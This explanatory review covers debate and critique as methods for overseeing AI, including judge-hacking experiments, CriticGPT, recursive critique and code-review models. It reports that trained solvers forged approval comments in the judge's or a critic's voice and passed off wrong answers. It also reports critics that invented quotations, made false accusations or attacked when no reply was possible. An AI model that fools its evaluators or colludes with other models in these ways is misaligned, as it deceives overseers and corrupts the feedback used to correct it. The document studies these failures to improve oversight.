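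Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right. A judge accepts 70 of the right answers and 15 of the 25 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 80% and an MCC of 0.40. After the solver has learned some tricks, the judge accepts 74 right answers and 23 wrong ones. Its accuracy falls only to 76%, but its MCC falls to 0.17 because it now accepts almost everything. MCC also falls if a critic persuades the judge to reject right answers.

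With the ordinary method, MCC fell steadily. The solver learned to approve its own work in comments written as if by the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments after 30% of training, and nearly all did after 60%. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a pile during the day, and a secretary types them from the top. Letter 8 is done before lunch, and the solver must count the possible typing orders after lunch. The solver assumed that letter 9 always arrives next and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 may already be done or may arrive later in the afternoon. The solver also made up approval from the critic and the judge to support its wrong answer, and the real judge accepted it.

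Tricks like these work on almost any problem. With a language-model judge, the solver earned nearly as much reward on new problems as on training problems. The gap was much wider when the solver was rewarded for correct answers. Kenton and colleagues infer that the ability to fool a judge carries over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does.

With debate, MCC took much longer to decline, and the solver did not develop the same habits, though it still took shortcuts. In one debate, the solver found the minimum of an expression by assuming a condition that no three positive numbers could meet. The critic explained this in fewer than 100 words, and the judge rejected the answer.

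Having an actual opponent seems important. Showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better led to faster hacking than the ordinary method. Making the solver write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy. In preliminary runs, a critic with fixed weights did no better than having no critic.

The result with fixed critics conflicts with Arcadia Alignment's finding that a fixed critic is usually enough. Over a long training run, the solver may find tricks that a fixed critic never learns to answer, and choosing among 50 solutions wouldn't reveal them. But Google DeepMind published no figures for these runs, and its fixed critics may have been poor.

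### A weaker judge and a third turn

In another experiment, the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The judge could then barely solve the problems itself, so it had to rely more on the arguments.

The ordinary method now led to hacking very quickly. Adding a critique slowed it, and adding a rebuttal by the solver slowed it further. With all three turns, the solver became almost as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a critique. Rebuttals had not helped the normal judge in preliminary runs, and they added almost nothing in Elasky and colleagues' successful debates. Their value may therefore depend on how much the judge can work out alone.

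When arguing to the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. The solver's rebuttals used bold type, capital letters and accusations. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics when it had read a rebuttal.

### Word limits on the critic

In the main experiment, the critic's private reasoning had no length limit, but its visible critique was limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for each excess word. In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge tended to accept longer arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that accuracy collapsed.

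A limit of 150 words prevented the collapse, though the critic still became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. Kenton and colleagues consider judge hacking the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players. But a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

Instructions did little to restrain the critic. In most runs, the prompt told it to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, because its reward came only from rejections. A prompt that asked for the strongest case against the solution led to the same behaviour.

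Even when the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, training with the reward brought its accuracy back to about the usual peak, with or without a critic. At first, the solver sometimes revealed that it was supposed to be wrong. This is a mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be harder to change than one following a prompt.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton are not very worried about a dishonest critic, because developers keep only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a lawyer who makes the strongest possible case whether or not the client is innocent. They concede that the theory requires both sides to try to win, and that already misaligned models might cooperate to fool the judge.

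A critic's dishonesty matters if it hides the difference between right and wrong answers. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and a more aggressive critic lowers these rates to 40% and 10%. The judge now rejects most right answers but still accepts them 30 percentage points more often than wrong ones, so the solver can keep improving. If the critic wins almost every time, that difference nearly vanishes and the solver has little to learn from.

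The judge also limits how much an honest critic can achieve. In a separate experiment, the researchers used the correct answers to train only the critic. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it improved slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or that the judge may have changed them too rarely.

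### Why two similar studies disagree

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with another 2026 study that trained debaters on competition mathematics. Its debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the main judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Debate again produced a more accurate solver than training on the judge's verdict alone, though a less accurate one than training on correct answers. But the judge's verdicts became worse during training, because the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In a longer format, the critic first agreed with the solver and then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The study ran each method only once.

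Kenton and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to task difficulty. The model in the other study could already solve and check most of its problems, which they think is why the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. In the Google DeepMind study, both roles had more to learn at the start. A critic that can already find most errors gains little from getting better at mathematics, so it may turn to rhetoric sooner.

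The length of the critiques may matter as much. In the other study, a turn could run to 768 tokens, or more than 500 words, while Google DeepMind's critics had at most 150 words. Without that limit, Google DeepMind's critics also hacked the judge. In both studies, then, critics learned to mislead the judge, and the studies differ mostly in how much the rules allowed this.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested whether hacking depends on the judge's own quality or on how the judge compares with the model in training. Wang trained two small models on school mathematics problems, without debate, against various judges in 12 combinations. Most of the judges were larger than the model they judged.

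Wang rated each judge by how often it scored a right answer above a wrong one before training. Judges that did this more often later accepted fewer of the wrong answers they had initially rejected (rank correlation of −0.69). A larger advantage over the model did not reliably protect the judge. In one comparison Wang had planned in advance, the judge with the larger advantage was fooled 3.5 times sooner. With only 12 combinations, Wang could not formally separate the two explanations.

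This evidence makes it plausible that the Llama judge was easier to fool because it was a poor judge, regardless of its opponents' ability. A model's size doesn't reliably predict how well it judges. Judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters later accepted between 37% and 85% of the errors they had initially rejected, depending on the model family.

A model can hack a judge without obvious tricks. In one of Wang's examples, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The model set out each step correctly but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and a judge with 7 billion parameters accepted it. A critic could point out this error in one sentence.

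No experiment has yet changed one factor at a time. Giving the Llama judge 100-word critiques, or running Google DeepMind's experiment with much longer critiques and a stronger judge, would help separate the effect of critique length from the effect of the judge.

### Three kinds of debater

Studying prompted debaters takes much less compute than training them, but a model's behaviour at the start of training is a poor guide to what it will learn. Google DeepMind's critic often conceded at first, and its solver learned to impersonate the judge only during training. Training does not always produce such changes, and Guan and Hou's small prover and estimator, for example, learned very little.

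| | Prompted | Best-of-N | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The instructions | Which output the developers use | The model's weights |
| What guides the change | Developers' trials | The score from a judge or its stand-in | The judge's verdicts over many questions |
| Can a trick learned on one question spread to others? | No | No | Yes |
| Evidence that debate helps | Elasky and colleagues: a critic helped some weaker judges | Arcadia Alignment: a critic stopped over-fitting on code and Lean proofs | Arnesen and colleagues: judge accuracy up 4 points; Kenton and colleagues: peak solver accuracy 2 points above ordinary RLAIF |
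| Does a stronger or trained critic help? | Only if it checks solutions better than the judge does | Little sign of it | Fixed critics did no better than none in preliminary runs |
| Main weakness | Model may argue poorly or refuse to lie | Limited to what the model already writes | Critics hack the judge unless the rules restrain them |

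## Models that write critiques

A critique is a debate that ends after its second move. One model gives an answer, another points out a flaw in it, and the judge decides without a reply from the first. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, describe training on this rule as two-step debate. In the notation of the 2018 theorem, it asks whether there is an answer *a* to the question *q* that the judge *H* still accepts after every possible critique *c*:

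$$\exists a\,\forall c\; H(q,a,c)$$

The judge only has to recognise a valid critique, which should be easier than finding the flaw unaided. But the judge gets no help checking the critique. Suppose a critic says that a program will crash if it receives an empty list. In a longer debate, the program's author could reply that an earlier function rejects empty lists, and the critic would have to show that this function fails. If the exchange ends with the critique, the judge has to find the earlier function or trust the critic.

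OpenAI trained its first critique models to imitate or satisfy human reviewers. Unlike debaters, the models were not rewarded for getting an answer rejected.

### Finding flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues trained language models on human examples to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game.

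To see whether critiques help people, the researchers asked labellers to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some labellers also saw eight critiques by the model, which they could use, edit or ignore. The summaries came from the model, from people working honestly, or from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw.

With help from model-written critiques, labellers found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. They criticised 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% without help, and the average rating they gave these summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

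These figures could also have risen because labellers accepted bad critiques. The people who had written the misleading summaries therefore checked what the labellers had found:

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The share of criticisms that were valid barely changed, so most of the gain came from valid ones. Even with help, labellers missed the hidden flaw 55% of the time.

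Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that the task was easy to evaluate, since it took people at most about ten minutes. People agreed on which of two critiques was better only about 75% of the time, no more often than they agreed on the better of two summaries. Critique is supposed to give the judge an easier question, but this result is no evidence that it did.

### Flaws a model detects but doesn't explain

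Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even of their own summaries, which were harder to criticise than those of smaller models. Labellers found no flaws in over 30% of the strongest model's summaries, compared with under 15% of the weakest model's. The models' ability to criticise grew faster than the difficulty of criticising their summaries. Saunders and colleagues had no strong reason to think this would always hold, and did not know whether it would still hold if models were trained with reinforcement learning to both summarise and criticise.

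They also tested whether models point out the flaws they can detect, using three measures:

- **Generation:** the quality of an average answer.
- **Discrimination:** the quality when the model writes two answers and the researchers keep the one it rates as less likely to be flawed.
- **Critique:** the quality when the model criticises both answers and the researchers keep the one with the less serious valid criticism, as judged by a person.

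Suppose 30% of a model's summaries are flawless. Choosing summaries by the model's ratings raises the share to 40%, while choosing them by its critiques raises it to 35%. The five-point gap suggests that the ratings reflect problems the critiques don't explain.

Discrimination beat critique on summaries, by about the same margin at every model size. It also beat critique on a logic task, but critique did better on addition and reading comprehension. The gap on summaries may have a harmless cause. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise the writing style of a labeller who often makes mistakes, without noticing any particular mistake.

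Otherwise, the gap is a problem for supervision, because a judge can't check a flaw that nobody describes. An honest debater has the same difficulty with an obfuscated argument.

### CriticGPT

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to review code. Most of its training data came from bugs that people had inserted on purpose:

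1. A contractor adds a subtle bug to code written by ChatGPT and describes it as if they had caught it in a review.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule.
3. The contractor ranks three model-written critiques alongside their own description of the bug.
4. A second model learns to predict these judgements, and CriticGPT trains to score highly on its predictions.

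In one example, a function was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path started with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a user could get around this check by giving another folder a similar name, such as "/safedir2". A reader can confirm the flaw in seconds but might not have noticed it alone.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per task. On errors that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues thought the human reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know particular code libraries or because the bugs were hard.

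By a rough extrapolation, an ordinary ChatGPT model would need about 30 times as much pre-training computation to catch as many inserted bugs as the model trained on critiques.

### Real bugs and false alarms

CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did. A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues controlled the balance by generating 28 critiques of each answer and choosing the one with the highest value of

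$$r+\lambda n$$

where *r* is the predicted human rating, *n* is the number of passages the critique comments on, and *λ* is a bonus for each comment. Suppose one critique has two comments and a rating of 1.0, and another has five comments and a rating of 0.4. With *λ* = 0.1, the short critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9. With *λ* = 0.3, the long one wins by 1.9 to 1.6.

The researchers did not know which balance would be best for training, because it was too expensive to train a separate model with each setting and compare the code the models wrote. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models, but acknowledged that critics might introduce consistent new errors into the ratings.

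When people edited CriticGPT's drafts, the resulting critiques were about as comprehensive as the model's own but contained fewer invented bugs. By deleting false claims, the editors did part of what an opponent's reply would do in a debate.

CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT training answers, most of them not code, that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found the problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second reviewers who saw no critique rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and the critiques may have misled some reviewers.

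### Critiques of critiques

A false alarm is less likely to mislead the judge if somebody criticises the critique. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this with up to three levels of critique in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. A first-level critic reads two answers to a question, compares them and gives its own answer. A second-level critic also reads two of these critiques, and a third-level critic also reads two critiques of critiques.

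When people filled every role, accuracy rose at each level. On school mathematics, it went from 66% for people answering alone to 83%, 91% and 94%. A majority vote of seven independent answers, which takes roughly as much work as the third level, scored 86%. The gain from the second level to the third was small, at two more correct answers out of 64 questions.

In the next experiment, a Qwen2.5 model wrote everything except the final judgement. The questions were harder, and the model was better at them than the human judges.

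| Questions and model | Model's first answer | Person alone | Person reads two answers | Also reads critiques | Also reads critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 46% | 44% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Mathematics, 72B | 63% | 44% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| English, 7B | 52% | 34% | 59% | 67% | 64% |
| English, 72B | 66% | 34% | 67% | 64% | 72% |

Most of the improvement came from reading the model's answers. Averaged over the four rows, people scored 62% with the answers, 64% when critiques were added, and 64% when critiques of critiques were added too. Adding critiques of critiques lowered accuracy in three of the four rows. This experiment gives little support to Wen, Lou and colleagues' hypothesis that each level is easier to judge than the one before, although they call their results encouraging.

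Models gained little when they filled every role. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's critique reached the right answer 55.5% of the time when one of the two answers it read was right, but only 1.1% of the time when both were wrong. Gemma 2 9B recovered from two wrong inputs 13.6% of the time at the first level, but only 2.7% of the time at the third. Adding levels seems to have made Gemma more likely to accept a shared mistake.

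This method restores debate's third move, the objection to a critique. But no model has to defend an answer, and none gains from defeating one. Wen, Lou and colleagues see this as an advantage, since a judge can reject both sides or accept an answer they agree on. However, when two critiques agree on a wrong answer, no model gains by objecting.

### Training a critic against a checker

Debate training gives the critic that reason to object, but the critic can then win by misleading the judge. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC* (short for Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic), prevent this by replacing the judge's opinion with an external check. A generator writes a text or program. A critic names one thing likely to be wrong with it, such as a date in a biography or an input that a program mishandles. A validator then checks only that point. If the critic is right, it scores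 1 and the generator 0, and otherwise the scores are reversed. The aim is

$$\max_{g}\,\min_{k}\;\mathbb{E}[R(s,a,c)]$$

where generator *g* produces output *a* for instruction *s*, critic *k* chooses the check *c*, and *R* is 1 if the output passes. A perfect critic would always find a failed check if one existed, so the generator could win reliably only by making no mistakes.

On eight-sentence biographies, this training raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9% for a model with 8 billion parameters. Training that checked every fact reached 86.7% and used 5.7 times as many checks. Tests with a smaller model show how much depended on the critic and the validator:

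| Training | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts per biography | Factual accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
| Validator gives random verdicts | 19.84 | 12.83 | 0.607 |
| Critic's weights fixed | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
| Critic trains too | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |

With a fixed critic, the generator scored slightly higher, but partly because it stated fewer facts. Training on random verdicts did slightly worse than no training.

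Gains were smaller on programming. Average scores over several benchmarks rose from 50.8 to 53.2 for one model and from 55.1 to 56.6 for another, about a point better than the best alternative in each case. During training, the rate at which a fixed critic's proposed tests exposed real errors gradually fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the trained critic's rate stayed above 39%. This fits Google DeepMind's preliminary finding that fixed critics did no better than having no critic.

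In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained critics to help another model revise its answers to mathematics problems. Rewarding a critic only for the revised answer worked poorly. Some reward schemes produced cautious critics that left wrong answers alone, and another produced critics so aggressive that they led the other model to change right answers to wrong ones. Neither kind of critic became good at judging whether an answer was right.

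The researchers therefore first rewarded the critic for judging the original answer correctly, then also rewarded it for improving the answer. On a set of competition problems, a small critic trained this way judged 82.8% of answers correctly, and 48.6% of the revised answers were correct. The best competing method scored 69.3% and 46.1%. So critics can get much better at detecting errors while the answers improve only a little. Both rewards require an answer key during training, which won't always be available in scalable oversight.

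### Code reviewers in daily use

OpenAI and Anthropic now use critique models on their own software. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's reviewer, part of its programming model Codex, in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. They considered CriticGPT unsuitable because it was designed for simpler tasks. The new reviewer can search the whole codebase and run code, which helped it find more serious problems and raise fewer false alarms.

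It also leaves out doubtful comments, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. A comment is worth making if

$$pB-V-(1-p)F>0$$

where *p* is the chance that it is right, *B* the cost it saves if right, *V* the cost of checking it, and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Suppose checking takes 10 minutes and a false alarm costs another 15. A comment about a bug that would waste an hour is worth making if *p* is above one third. If the bug would waste only 12 minutes, *p* has to be above 93%.

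Code authors at OpenAI revise their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. The rate is 46% for changes written entirely by Codex and 53% for changes written by people. Trębacz and colleagues consider these rates similar and see no sign that oversight is weakening. But the same model writes and reviews the code, so it may overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. In a test on known bugs, cutting the reviewer's thinking time hurt its performance more on model-written code than on human-written code.

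Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a system in which several agents look for bugs, then verify them to remove false alarms. Since Anthropic introduced it, the share of the company's proposed code changes that receive substantive review comments has risen from 16% to 54%. Engineers mark fewer than 1% of the system's findings as incorrect. The verification step partly serves as a reply to the critiques, but it adds time and expense. InfoQ (2026) reported that some developers doubted whether reviews that take 20 minutes and cost $15 to $25 would be practical for busy teams.

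Both companies were reporting on their own products, and neither figure measures how often a comment is right. An engineer may ignore a false alarm without marking it as incorrect, or change code because that is quicker than arguing.

These figures are also weak evidence of how well critics supervise training. Trębacz and colleagues supervise training with separate checks, which are meant to catch as many errors as possible, even if they raise more false alarms.

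### Did critique keep the useful part of debate?

One explanation for these successes is that most of the benefit of a debate comes from the opponent's first objection. In Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings, rebuttals added almost nothing. The bugs in the CriticGPT study were hard to find. Contractors had tried to get them past an existing critic, and experienced reviewers often missed them, yet people could recognise them once a critique pointed them out. Anthropic describes a real one-line change that would have broken a service's login system. The failure was easy to miss but "obvious once pointed out", and the engineer said they would not have caught it alone. If most serious errors are like this, a judge seldom needs to see a rebuttal to the objection.

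The other explanation is that researchers mostly tested critique on tasks where flaws were easy to confirm. Saunders and colleagues chose their artificial tasks partly because critiques would be easier to evaluate than answers. CriticGPT's raters had a description of the inserted bug. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on unmodified code, the critics did much worse, probably because raters without a known bug agreed less about which critique was better. In *RLAC*, training failed when the validator's verdicts were unreliable. McAleese and colleagues did not investigate bugs spread across many lines, which may be hard to locate or explain. They also thought a single critique might be much weaker than debate.

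A code review comment can be specific and still hard to check. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) said that even very experienced engineers struggled to tell whether comments on other people's code were right. Several times she had dismissed a Codex comment on her own code, then found after an hour's work that it was right. Most developers won't spend an hour on a comment they think is wrong, so figures based on their reactions undercount valid comments that are hard to confirm. A critic trained on those reactions would learn to stop making such comments.

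The two explanations are compatible. Critique clearly helps when a flaw is hard to find but quick to confirm, as many software bugs seem to be. The experiments provide much less evidence about flaws that take long to confirm, which longer debates are supposed to break down into smaller questions, and none about obfuscated arguments. A critic that had read only the same short passage would not have caught the false marriage proposal in OpenAI's book summaries.

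Researchers could test whether stopping after the critique is a mistake by inserting bugs that are equally hard to find but take different amounts of time to confirm, and letting the code's author reply to the critic in half of the reviews. If replies help more when bugs take longer to confirm, stopping after the critique has a drawback that the existing experiments were too easy to reveal. Google DeepMind's training runs already suggest this, since a rebuttal helped only the weakened judge.
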